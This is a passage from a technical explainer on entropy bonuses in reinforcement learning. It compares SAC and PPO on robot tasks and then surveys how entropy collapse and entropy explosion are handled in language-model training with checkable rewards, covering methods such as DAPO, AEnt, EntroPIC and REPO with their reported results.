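In a simplified version of the quadrotor task, the learner controlled only thrust and pitch. SAC learned this version quickly but always failed on the realistic one, while PPO succeeded. This fits the explanation based on precision, although controlling four rotors is harder in other ways.

SAC did better on the other three tasks: Obstacle2D, Acrobot and Hopper (the one-legged robot from earlier sections). In Obstacle2D, a wall stands between the learner and its goal. The learner receives a reward for getting closer, 500 for reaching the goal and −200 for hitting the wall. PPO moved to a spot in front of the wall, and its policy then became less and less random, so it never found the way round. Something similar happened in Acrobot, where the learner has to swing a two-part arm upright and hold it there. PPO swung the arm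 up but repeatedly let it fall. Both failures look like entropy collapse.

Zhang and colleagues trained two sets of Q-values on the same data to see how entropy affected SAC. The soft set included future entropy and guided the policy as usual, while the plain set predicted only the task reward. They mapped both sets across possible actions in a chosen state.

In one such state the vehicle was about to leave its path. The soft Q-values were high over a broad region of actions, and SAC's preferred action took the vehicle further off course. The plain Q-values were high only in a small region of actions that braked the vehicle and steered it back, and PPO had learned an action in that region. In the quadrotor task, SAC gave too little upward thrust to stay on the path, while the plain Q-values favoured a correction like PPO's.

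The two maps are better evidence about entropy than the difference in scores between SAC and PPO, because both maps come from the same SAC run. But Zhang and colleagues selected the states, so the maps don't show how often the two sets of values disagree.

Disagreement between the soft and plain Q-values can also be useful. In one Hopper state, the soft Q-values favoured leaning forward, a risky move with lower plain Q-values than more stable poses. The robot could recover, and the move led to better behaviour later. The vehicle and the quadrotor had less chance to recover from a mistake.

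### A variant that checks for disagreement

Zhang and colleagues next changed SAC to use the plain Q-values wherever entropy seemed misleading. For each state in a training batch, their variant, SAC-AdaEnt, samples several actions and computes the cosine similarity between the vector of their soft Q-values and the vector of their plain ones. If the similarity is above a threshold, the policy update uses the soft values, and otherwise it uses the plain ones. The update keeps its own entropy term in both cases, so the method resembles SACLite in states where it uses the plain values.

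The table gives average scores with standard deviations, and higher is better. Soft Q-learning is another algorithm that counts entropy as reward.

| Method | Vehicle | Quadrotor | Hopper |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC, temperature 0.2 | −2,004 ± 868 | −475 ± 245 | 3,484 ± 324 |
| SAC, automatic temperature | −1,552 ± 637 | −667 ± 233 | 2,572 ± 901 |
| SAC-AdaEnt | −1,250 ± 725 | −248 ± 45 | 3,285 ± 958 |
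| Soft Q-learning | −2,715 ± 453 | −6,083 ± 1,632 | 2,998 ± 158 |
| Soft Q-learning with the same check | −2,078 ± 267 | −4,499 ± 864 | 3,116 ± 25 |

SAC-AdaEnt largely corrected the behaviour that had caused the failures. In the trajectories Zhang and colleagues show, the vehicle brakes and returns to its path, and the quadrotor climbs back towards its target. Scores improved more clearly for the quadrotor than for the vehicle, where the results vary widely. On Hopper, Obstacle2D and Acrobot, average scores stayed close to SAC's or improved. Automatic temperature tuning was less reliable, helping the vehicle but not the quadrotor. It sets one temperature for all states, whereas SAC-AdaEnt can ignore future entropy in one state and count it in another.

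Zhang and colleagues present the variant as a test of their explanation rather than a practical algorithm, because it needs Q-values from across the whole action range. With ten values per control, the vehicle's two controls give 100 combinations, which is feasible, but the walking robot's eight joints give 100 million. Another weakness is that the cosine similarity can be close to 1 even when the soft and plain values rank the actions in opposite order. For example, it is above 0.9999 if two actions have soft values of −100 and −101 and plain values of −101 and −100.

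The experiments also do not test the simplest alternative, using plain Q-values in every state, as SACLite does. SACLite might have fixed the failures on the vehicle and quadrotor tasks equally well, though it could have lost some of the benefit SAC got from entropy on Hopper.

### Does comparing SAC with PPO isolate entropy?

SAC and PPO differ in much more than entropy. SAC reuses old experience and bootstraps from Q-values, while PPO learns from fresh data and clips its updates. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, they also used different activation functions and, on most tasks, different learning rates. Other robotics research has found causes of SAC's failures that have little to do with an entropy reward.

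In *Getting SAC to Work on a Massive Parallel Simulator*, Raffin (2025) investigated why SAC learned nothing on a simulated four-legged robot that PPO trained in minutes. The software allowed each action to range from −100 to 100, so an action could request a change of 1,432 degrees in a joint. PPO began with small actions and, even after training, used less than 5 per cent of the range. SAC scales its policy to the full range allowed, so the robot thrashed from the start. SAC began to learn when Raffin cut the range to 3 per cent of its original size. It solved the task after Raffin also gave it a network like PPO's and a starting temperature of 0.006, although PPO remained slightly better. Raffin made the last two changes together, so it is unclear how much the lower temperature contributed.

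Sabatini, Li and Hutter (2026), in *Bridging the Gap*, went further by training SAC on seven simulated legged robots on rough ground. They based the action limits on the robots' joints, started with small random movements, included five steps of reward in each target, and treated time limits as interruptions instead of failures. SAC then matched PPO on the five four-legged robots and beat it on the two humanoids, using reward functions others had written for PPO. SAC needed more computing time than PPO, and its results varied more between seeds.

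This version of SAC still counted entropy as reward, so SAC can work on difficult robots with an entropy reward. But its temperature started at only 0.001. At that temperature, the trap in the toy problem could reduce the reward by at most 0.0023, so the result doesn't contradict Zhang and colleagues. Sabatini and colleagues credit entropy for the advantage on the humanoids, but they didn't train a version without it, and they consider it an open question when entropy helps.

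Experiments with humanoids also show how easy it is to overstate entropy's role in instability. *FastTD3* (2025) reported that a fast version of SAC was unstable, and suggested that the cause was maximising entropy over many joints. Later that year, in *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes*, Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025) stabilised the algorithm without removing entropy. They found that a high starting temperature, combined with a policy that could become very random, sometimes caused excessive exploration, so they limited the policy's spread and started the temperature at 0.001. Automatic tuning consistently worked better than the fixed temperatures they tried. They also changed other parts of the algorithm, including how it combines its two Q-networks, so the temperature was only one of several causes.

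A cleaner test keeps the algorithm the same and adds or removes the entropy reward. Choe and Kim (2025), in *Maximum Entropy SoftMax Policy Gradient via Entropy Advantage Estimation*, added an entropy reward to PPO and TRPO, an earlier relative of PPO, and estimated future entropy separately from task reward. The change improved optimisation, exploration and performance in new situations across various environments. An entropy reward can therefore help the kind of algorithm that Zhang and colleagues used as their example of learning without one.

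*Mind Your Entropy* (Zhan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar separation in a relative of SAC. One network predicts the task reward and another predicts future entropy, so changing the temperature no longer shifts either network's targets. With five seeds per task, the method scored 12,542 on Humanoid, compared with 10,829 for the version it builds on. However, the policy update still adds the temperature times the predicted future entropy to the predicted reward, so entropy can still misdirect the policy. At a temperature of 1, the policy would still favour the bad state in the toy problem. The method also controls total entropy over time, and Zhan and colleagues allowed much less of it on Humanoid and Walker2d because those robots easily fall when their actions are too random.

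### High temperature and missing data

In the toy problem, SAC would make the same mistake even with perfect value estimates. In May 2026, Hussing, d'Aliberti and colleagues demonstrated in *Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning* that a high temperature can also make the estimates themselves wrong. Their example has a single state, actions between −5 and 5, and a reward with peaks at −2 and 2. They filled SAC's memory with actions between −3 and 0 and did not let it collect any more, so it had data about the left peak but none about the right one.

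At a temperature of 0.1, the Q-network overestimated the value of actions absent from the data, but the policy was narrow enough to exclude most of them and settled on the left peak. At 0.15, the policy initially spread across the whole range, then drifted right towards these unseen actions and eventually stopped favouring actions with high true reward.

The cause is bootstrapping. Each target includes the estimated value of an action sampled from the current policy, and a wide policy often samples actions whose values the network can only extrapolate. If an estimate is too high, it raises the targets, and training on those targets raises the estimates further. No real reward corrects the error because the data contain no such actions. The policy then moves towards the overestimated actions, while the entropy bonus keeps it wide enough to go on sampling them.

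A temperature of 0.15 has no special significance for other tasks. No action in this example earns more than about 0.56. Spreading a uniform policy from the three units with data to all ten adds 1.2 nats of entropy, worth 0.12 at the lower temperature and 0.18 at the higher one, or roughly a fifth and a third of the highest reward. The fixed data set makes the problem more severe, because in ordinary training the learner could also try the unfamiliar actions and correct its estimates. Removing entropy from the value targets would probably not be enough to prevent the problem, because an entropy term in the policy update also widens the policy.

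Hussing and colleagues still wanted to use high temperatures, because these can make runs with different seeds behave more alike. If one run estimates the values of two actions as 1 and 0.8, and another as 0.8 and 1, then at a temperature of 0.2 the first run picks the first action 73 per cent of the time and the second run 27 per cent. At a temperature of 1, the figures are 55 and 45 per cent. Hussing and colleagues proved that two such policies differ by no more than a chosen limit if the temperature rises in proportion to the largest difference between their Q-values.

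A single run has no access to other runs' estimates, so Hussing and colleagues' method, QED, uses the disagreement between SAC's own two Q-networks. It raises the temperature in states where the networks disagree and lowers it as they come to agree, but never below the level set by SAC's automatic tuning. On its own, this could worsen the lack of data, since the networks may disagree most where data are scarce. The researchers therefore combine QED with safeguards for the value estimates. Layer normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a network, keeps the estimates from growing without limit on unfamiliar actions, though they can still be wrong. A stronger safeguard is to train a model of the environment and use it to generate data for actions missing from the stored experience.

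In tests on 18 simulated control tasks with ten seeds each, QED reduced the differences between independently trained policies by about two orders of magnitude, with little loss of performance at well-chosen settings. At the strictest setting, returns fell by about 5 per cent with model-generated data and by more than 10 per cent with layer normalisation alone. The variation in returns between seeds fell by up to half, but only with model-generated data. Without that data, some runs became unstable and failed to learn. Fixed high temperatures also made policies more alike, but at the closest match they gave average returns about 7 per cent lower than QED's.

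## Entropy bonuses in language-model training

Most of the failures in the last two sections came from including entropy in the value estimates, and using it only in the policy update, as SACLite does, often prevented them. Developers who train language models with an entropy bonus usually add it only to the policy update, and many of their algorithms have no value estimates. The bonus can still fail, because a language model chooses each token from roughly 100,000 options and may need thousands of tokens to finish an answer.

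### Learning from checkable answers

A language model writes text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. In this kind of training, each token is an action, and the state is the question plus everything the model has written so far. The policy gives a probability for every token in the vocabulary. When the answer is complete, a program checks it, for example by comparing a numerical answer with the correct one or running code against tests. *Magistral* (2025) describes the reward that the AI company Mistral used for its first reasoning model. An answer in the required format received 0.1, plus another 0.9 if it was correct, with small adjustments for length and language.

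This reward is sparse, so Mistral also tried a denser one for programming problems, based on the fraction of tests passed. With the denser reward, training discarded only a third as much data, but after 250 steps the model scored 2 per cent lower on a coding benchmark.

GRPO, introduced earlier for robots that follow instructions, is a common algorithm for this training. The model writes several answers to each question, and every token in an answer gets the same advantage, which is the answer's reward minus the group's average. If two of eight answers earn 1 and the rest earn 0, each token in a correct answer has an advantage of 0.75 and each token in a wrong answer has an advantage of −0.25. Most versions then divide the advantages by the standard deviation of the group's rewards and apply PPO's clipped update.

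### Why entropy usually falls

The network gives each token a score, z(a), and the probability p(a) is proportional to exp(z(a)). Suppose that a policy gradient step changes the scores in one state directly. On average it changes them by

Δz(a) = η p(a) A(a)

where η is the step size and A(a) the advantage. Raising the score of token a by a small amount changes the entropy H at the rate −p(a) [ log p(a) + H ]. Multiplying the two and adding over all tokens gives

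ΔH ≈ −η Σ p(a) [ log p(a) + H ] p(a) A(a) = −η Cov( log p, pA )

The average of log p is −H, so the bracket measures how far a token's log-probability lies above the average, and the sum is a covariance. Cui and colleagues (2025) proved this result, and *EntroPIC* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) built a method on it. If the update instead changes each score by ηA, the extra factor p disappears, and entropy changes by −η times the covariance of log-probability and advantage.

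Suppose a model picks the right token 90 per cent of the time and a wrong one 10 per cent, with rewards of 1 and 0. The advantages are 0.1 and −0.9, and entropy changes by −0.036η. If the rare token is the right one, the advantages become −0.1 and 0.9, and entropy rises by 0.036η. A pretrained model usually gives good answers a higher probability than bad ones, so the first case is more common and entropy falls.

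Entropy falls faster with repeated updates on the same batch. *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues, 2026) found that the policy lost nearly 90 per cent of its entropy under GRPO, which went through each batch twice. It lost considerably less under RLOO, a similar method that updates only once on each batch.

Some of this loss of entropy is a normal part of learning, but it can also stop further learning, because a nearly certain policy hardly changes, as in Ahmed and colleagues' grid. In *On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms*, Shen (2025) proved that the size of a language model's policy gradient is at most twice the total entropy of an answer.

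### Why a bonus is riskier with a large vocabulary

Suppose that only ten of the 100,000 tokens in a vocabulary are good continuations at some point in an answer. A policy that spreads its probability evenly over those ten has an entropy of ln 10, or 2.30 nats. It can only raise its entropy further by giving probability to bad tokens, and an entropy bonus rewards it for doing so up to 11.5 nats, the entropy of a uniform policy over the whole vocabulary.

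A small chance of error at each token adds up over a long answer. Moving 0.1 per cent of the probability to bad tokens raises entropy by only 0.017 nats, but at that rate only 13.5 per cent of 2,000-token answers contain no bad token (0.999 to the power of 2,000). Not all the other answers are wrong, because a model can recover from some slips. A robot choosing among four directions has far fewer ways to go wrong than a language model.

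The exponential rule from the first section shows how small the temperature α must be. Papers on language models call α the entropy coefficient, since "temperature" there usually means a sampling setting. If each bad token lowers the expected reward by Δ, the 99,990 bad tokens together are 9,999 × exp(−Δ/α) times as probable as the good ones. Keeping that ratio below 0.1 per cent requires α to be less than about Δ/16. With only ten bad tokens, α would need to be less than about Δ/7.

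The reduction in expected reward from a bad token, Δ, also varies from question to question. If the model solves a problem once in a hundred attempts, a bad token can lower its expected reward by only about 0.01. GRPO's division by the standard deviation only partly evens this out, so an entropy coefficient that is harmless on easy questions can be far too large on hard ones.

Shen's theory leads to a similar conclusion. Let k be the size of the vocabulary, T the length of an answer and N the number of optimal answers. After training has reduced the gradient to a size of at most ε, the average reward falls short of the best possible by at most

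ε² / (2αC) + α ( T log k − log N )

where C depends on how well the policy explores the optimal answers. A larger coefficient shrinks the first term but increases the second. With ten good tokens at each of 2,000 steps and α at 0.002, the second term is about 37, although a checkable answer typically earns at most about 1. The bound therefore guarantees nothing at that length, which is not the same as proving that the bonus does harm. It also counts entropy as part of the return, whereas Shen's experiments put the bonus in the loss.

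Shen also tested the idea on an artificial task with 100,000 actions. The bonus helped when 10 or 15 of the actions were optimal, but not when only 1 or 5 were.

*Correlation-Aware Exploration for Long-Trace Reasoning* (2026) attributes the fragility of entropy bonuses to the least likely tokens, for which the factor log p in the entropy formula is largest in magnitude. Each of these tokens has little influence because its probability is tiny, but there are tens of thousands of them, and a strong enough bonus can push the policy all the way to a uniform distribution. Lowering entropy doesn't have this problem because it only pushes negligible probabilities closer to zero.

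### The same coefficient, opposite results

The clearest evidence that a fixed coefficient is unreliable comes from *Magistral*. Mistral trained a 3-billion-parameter model on mathematics, then repeated the training on a mixture of mathematics and code with the same entropy coefficient. Entropy fell despite the bonus when the model trained on mathematics alone, but exploded on the mixture. This shows that a coefficient may not transfer between data sets, but not how much performance suffers, because *Magistral* gives only entropy curves for this test, not accuracy curves, and doesn't report whether the runs were repeated.

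A coefficient can also stop working within a single run. Shen added an entropy bonus with a fixed coefficient of 0.002 to GRPO. Entropy stayed steady at first, but after about 200 steps it began to fluctuate wildly and the test scores levelled off.

The first section described the entropy collapse of a search agent from *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026). The next two versions of the agent had an entropy bonus, and depending on the coefficient, either the entropy collapsed again or the output became noise. Verma argues that no constant coefficient could have worked, because the pressure towards collapse changes during training. A coefficient that balances the pressure at step 50 may be too weak at step 200 and too strong at step 400.

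The covariance result supports this argument. When every answer to a question earns the same reward, all the advantages are zero, so nothing lowers entropy, but the bonus keeps raising it. However, results from two versions of one small agent can't prove that every constant fails, and other teams have used a bonus successfully. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, notes strong results with and without a bonus and concludes that its importance depends heavily on context.

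Mistral and Shen both added the entropy bonus to the loss rather than the reward. Their runs had no value estimates for the bonus to inflate and no moving target like the one that caused problems in SAC, and the bonus still failed. Keeping entropy out of the reward avoids some of its side effects, but an entropy term in the loss can still make the policy too random.

### Raising the upper clipping limit

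Mistral dropped the entropy bonus and changed the clipping instead. PPO's usual upper limit removes the incentive to raise a token's probability by more than 20 per cent, which mainly holds back unlikely tokens. A token with a positive advantage and a probability of 0.01 reaches the limit at 0.012, while one at 0.9 never reaches it, because a 20 per cent rise would take its probability above 1.

Park, Kim and colleagues (2025) showed in theory and experiments that clipping positive-advantage updates lowers entropy and clipping negative-advantage updates raises it (*Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning*). Entropy collapse can therefore come from the clipping rule as well as the reward.

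DAPO, a variant of GRPO, raises the upper limit from 20 to 28 per cent and keeps the lower one at 20. The difference is small for one batch but compounds, so that after ten batches a token that always grows to its limit becomes 6 times as likely under the old limit and 12 times under the new one. In Mistral's comparison, a higher limit kept entropy up on mathematics and let it fall on the mixture, as the researchers wanted in both cases. They still had to adjust the limit by hand between 26 and 28 per cent during the main run to keep entropy steady.

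Raising the upper limit alone worked less well for others. In Verma's fourth version, it only delayed the collapse, and Verma warns that a test shorter than the delay would make the problem look solved. Petrenko and colleagues found that DAPO's entropy sometimes rose out of control instead. Their remedy, ADAPO, raises the upper limit by 5 per cent whenever entropy is below its starting level and lowers it by 5 per cent whenever entropy is above that level, keeping the limit between 0.2 and 0.32.

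They also found that rounding can reverse the effect of the limits. Common training software rounds log-probabilities to bfloat16, a 16-bit format, before computing the ratio between new and old probabilities. The rounding errors go in both directions, but taking the exponential enlarges the upward ones more, so the ratio is too high on average. Updates then reach the upper limit too early and the lower one too late, which lowers entropy. When they computed the ratio at full precision and trained in a more precise 16-bit format, DAPO's entropy on one task rose instead of collapsing. Rounding errors may therefore have caused some of the collapses that earlier papers attributed to algorithms.

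### Adjusting the bonus during training

A second approach keeps the bonus in the loss but varies its coefficient. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes a version that adjusts the coefficient to keep entropy above a threshold, which is set to the model's entropy before training (0.37).

Shen's method, AEnt, adjusts the entropy bonus's coefficient to keep entropy between a floor and a ceiling, which were 0.15 and 0.24 in one experiment. If entropy falls to 0.10, which is 0.05 below the floor, the coefficient rises by 0.002 × 0.05, or 0.0001, and it keeps rising after each batch until entropy recovers. If entropy goes above the ceiling, the coefficient falls in the same way. AEnt also keeps the coefficient between 0.0006 and 0.009 so that a sudden swing in entropy can't change it too much.

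AEnt also drops the least likely quarter or third of the vocabulary and rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to 1 before computing the entropy. The policy therefore gets no bonus for spreading probability to the dropped tokens. Tens of thousands of poor tokens remain, however, and the highest possible entropy falls by only about 0.4 nats.

The table compares AEnt with plain GRPO and with a fixed bonus on two 1.5-billion-parameter models. The scores are average percentages across six mathematics benchmarks, and the hours are the GPU time needed to match GRPO's best score.

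| Method | Base model: score | Base model: hours | Distilled model: score | Distilled model: hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 45.0 | 57 | 61.6 | 237 |
| GRPO with a fixed bonus | 45.2 | 49 | 62.5 | 215 |
| AEnt | 46.8 | 35 | 64.4 | 186 |

The fixed bonus sped up learning somewhat but hardly improved the final score. AEnt did better on both counts, though the margins are modest for a comparison without repeated training runs. In one test, the adjustable coefficient mainly prevented wasted text. When Shen kept AEnt's restricted vocabulary but fixed the coefficient, the score stayed about the same, but entropy rose sharply midway through training and the model wrote longer answers with repeated reasoning.

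### Changing the weight of individual tokens

Other methods use no explicit bonus and instead change how strongly each token affects the policy update. Clip-Cov, which Cui and colleagues proposed along with the covariance result, finds tokens whose log-probability and advantage have a high covariance and ignores a small number of them. Verma's fifth version ignored about 2 tokens in 10,000, raised the upper clipping limit and used no bonus. Entropy oscillated less and less, then drifted slowly from 0.73 towards 0.64 by step 750, and accuracy on simple questions was still improving.

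Yang and colleagues' method, EntroPIC, borrows a feedback controller from engineering. The controller doesn't set the coefficient of a bonus. It changes the balance between tokens from good answers, which tend to lower entropy when the policy reinforces them, and tokens from bad answers, which tend to raise it. The weights are 1 + c for positive advantages and 1 − c for negative ones, where

c = K₁ × (present entropy − target) + K₂ × (sum of all past differences)

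Yang and colleagues set K₁ to 1, K₂ to 0.01 and the target to 0.1. If entropy is 0.05, the first term is −0.05, so good answers get a weight of 0.95 and bad ones 1.05. If the shortfall lasts for 100 steps, the second term adds another −0.05. The second term matters when the learner updates several times on old data, because with the first term alone, entropy then settles at the wrong value. The controller reweights only tokens with a probability above 0.95, which have the largest effect on entropy.

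Yang and colleagues trained a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics. When each batch was used for a single update, average accuracy was 55.2 per cent with GRPO, 56.9 with an adaptive entropy bonus and 58.7 with EntroPIC. The share of problems solved at least once in several attempts also rose, from 73.2 per cent with GRPO to 77.0 with EntroPIC, so the gain did not come from repeating the same solutions more reliably. With repeated updates, accuracy was 49.3 per cent with GRPO, 52.2 with the first term of EntroPIC's controller and 54.7 with both terms. Clip-Cov did badly in the single-update setting, where entropy rose and training became unstable. Yang and colleagues proved that EntroPIC brings entropy to its target, which the user still has to choose.

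Petrenko and colleagues alter the advantage itself. Their method, REPO, replaces A with

A − βL

where L is the token's log-probability minus the average log-probability in that state. In the simpler form of the covariance result, this changes Cov(log p, A) to Cov(log p, A) − β Var(log p). A variance is never negative, so a positive β always pushes entropy up compared with the ordinary update, and a negative one pushes it down.

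REPO-R, the version tested most, sets β to a proportion of the advantage's size. With a proportion of 0.05, a token whose log-probability is 3 below the average has its advantage raised from 1 to 1.15 if the answer is right, and from −1 to −0.85 if it is wrong. Training therefore reinforces unlikely tokens more strongly after right answers and penalises them less after wrong ones. The program doubles the proportion when entropy is below its initial level and halves it when entropy is above. If halving isn't enough to bring entropy down, the program reverses the proportion's sign.

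Petrenko and colleagues prove that another version of the method, REPO-D, is formally equivalent to an entropy bonus. It needs only the probability of the token the model chose, whereas computing an exact bonus requires probabilities for the whole vocabulary, which takes a lot of memory. The practical differences from a fixed bonus are the estimate's lower memory use and the changing weight.

REPO-R scored higher than GRPO, and ADAPO higher than DAPO, on competition mathematics and on AppWorld, a benchmark for agents that use tools. The researchers also trained models on one of these tasks and then the other, with three seeds each. Models first trained with GRPO learned much less from the second task than those first trained with REPO-R or DAPO. But the best AppWorld results, 79 and 71 per cent on its two test sets, came from plain RLOO with the more exact number format and no entropy control.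 Avoiding repeated updates may work better than any of these methods, although it slows training on large computer systems.

### Falling or rising entropy?

All these remedies treat falling entropy as the main danger. In November 2026, *Diagnosing and Stabilizing RLVR Training through Entropy Dynamics* argued that the sharpest failures come from rising entropy. The researchers trained 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 and Gemma3 models in four combinations of model and data. They counted a run as collapsed if its reward fell by more than half within 50 steps and stayed down. In all four combinations, entropy rose sharply as reward fell.

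Rising entropy could be a symptom of collapse rather than a cause, so the researchers tested whether limiting the rise would prevent collapse. They used a version of the covariance result to predict whether each token's update would raise or lower entropy. The running total followed the measured entropy fairly closely until the collapse. They then trained again, ignoring tokens whose updates would raise entropy by more than a small amount, and all four runs remained stable. When they also ignored tokens whose updates would lower entropy considerably, all four runs collapsed earlier than with no filter. With Gemma3 on one mathematics data set, collapse began at about step 250 with both filters, compared with about step 500 with none.

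The second filter is the more informative part of the experiment, because if the first had worked merely by making the updates smaller, removing more of them should have helped further. The result is good evidence that entropy-raising updates drove these collapses, but it doesn't quite show that entropy itself was the cause. Those updates also reward unlikely tokens or penalise likely ones, and either could do damage in another way.

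The researchers also chose settings they knew would lead to collapse, so the experiment can't show how common this failure is. Every run made four updates per batch, and the settings came from DAPO, which raises the upper clipping limit to counter falling entropy.

The two camps may be describing different failures. In the runs by Shen and by Yang and colleagues, low entropy accompanied scores that stopped improving or slowly declined. In the November experiments, models suddenly lost reward. A developer can encounter both problems, and treating the first can cause the second, as Mistral's entropy bonus did when the data included code.

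*Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) compares several methods on models with 3 and 7 billion parameters and casts doubt on the level of entropy as a guide to accuracy. The ranking of methods by accuracy does not follow their ranking by entropy. GTPO drove entropy almost to zero early in training, yet its models solved 61 and 71 per cent of problems on MATH500, a standard mathematics test set. The accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter model trained with Clip-Cov fell from 60.8 per cent to 0.2 per cent between steps 3,600 and 4,000. Its answers grew until they hit the length limit, and most no longer contained a final result. By then almost every attempt failed, so the advantages were usually zero and Clip-Cov had few tokens to act on.

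Petrenko and colleagues find that runs with more entropy over the whole of training tend to score higher, especially on AppWorld, but this is only a correlation. Entropy targets also differ too much between projects to suggest a single healthy level. EntroPIC used a target of 0.1, while Verma accepted 0.64.

A case from October 2026 supports the concern about falling entropy. In *Long-MDR*, Tai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter agent to answer questions by searching the web and inspecting images, with up to 75 rounds of tool use per question. During training, entropy dropped sharply and scores stopped improving. The researchers returned to the checkpoint at step 20, before the drop, raised the coefficient of their ordinary entropy bonus to 0.005 and continued training. Entropy eventually recovered, and the agent scored higher on validation questions than it had in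 the original run.

Tai and colleagues intervene only when entropy falls and reward stalls at the same time, since falling entropy alone can mean that the agent is learning. They prefer not to use a strong bonus from the start, because the agent already explores enough early on and needs to exploit what it finds. MeSO does the reverse, giving SAC a large entropy reward at first and then withdrawing it.

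The rescued run doesn't isolate the effect of the entropy bonus, because Tai and colleagues also cut the learning rate by a quarter, from 0.000002 to 0.0000015, which alone could have slowed the loss of entropy. They report no run that made only one of the two changes. The rescued run lasted just five more steps, each with 512 attempts at answering questions. That was long enough to get past the plateau, but too short to show whether a coefficient of 0.005 would later have made entropy explode.
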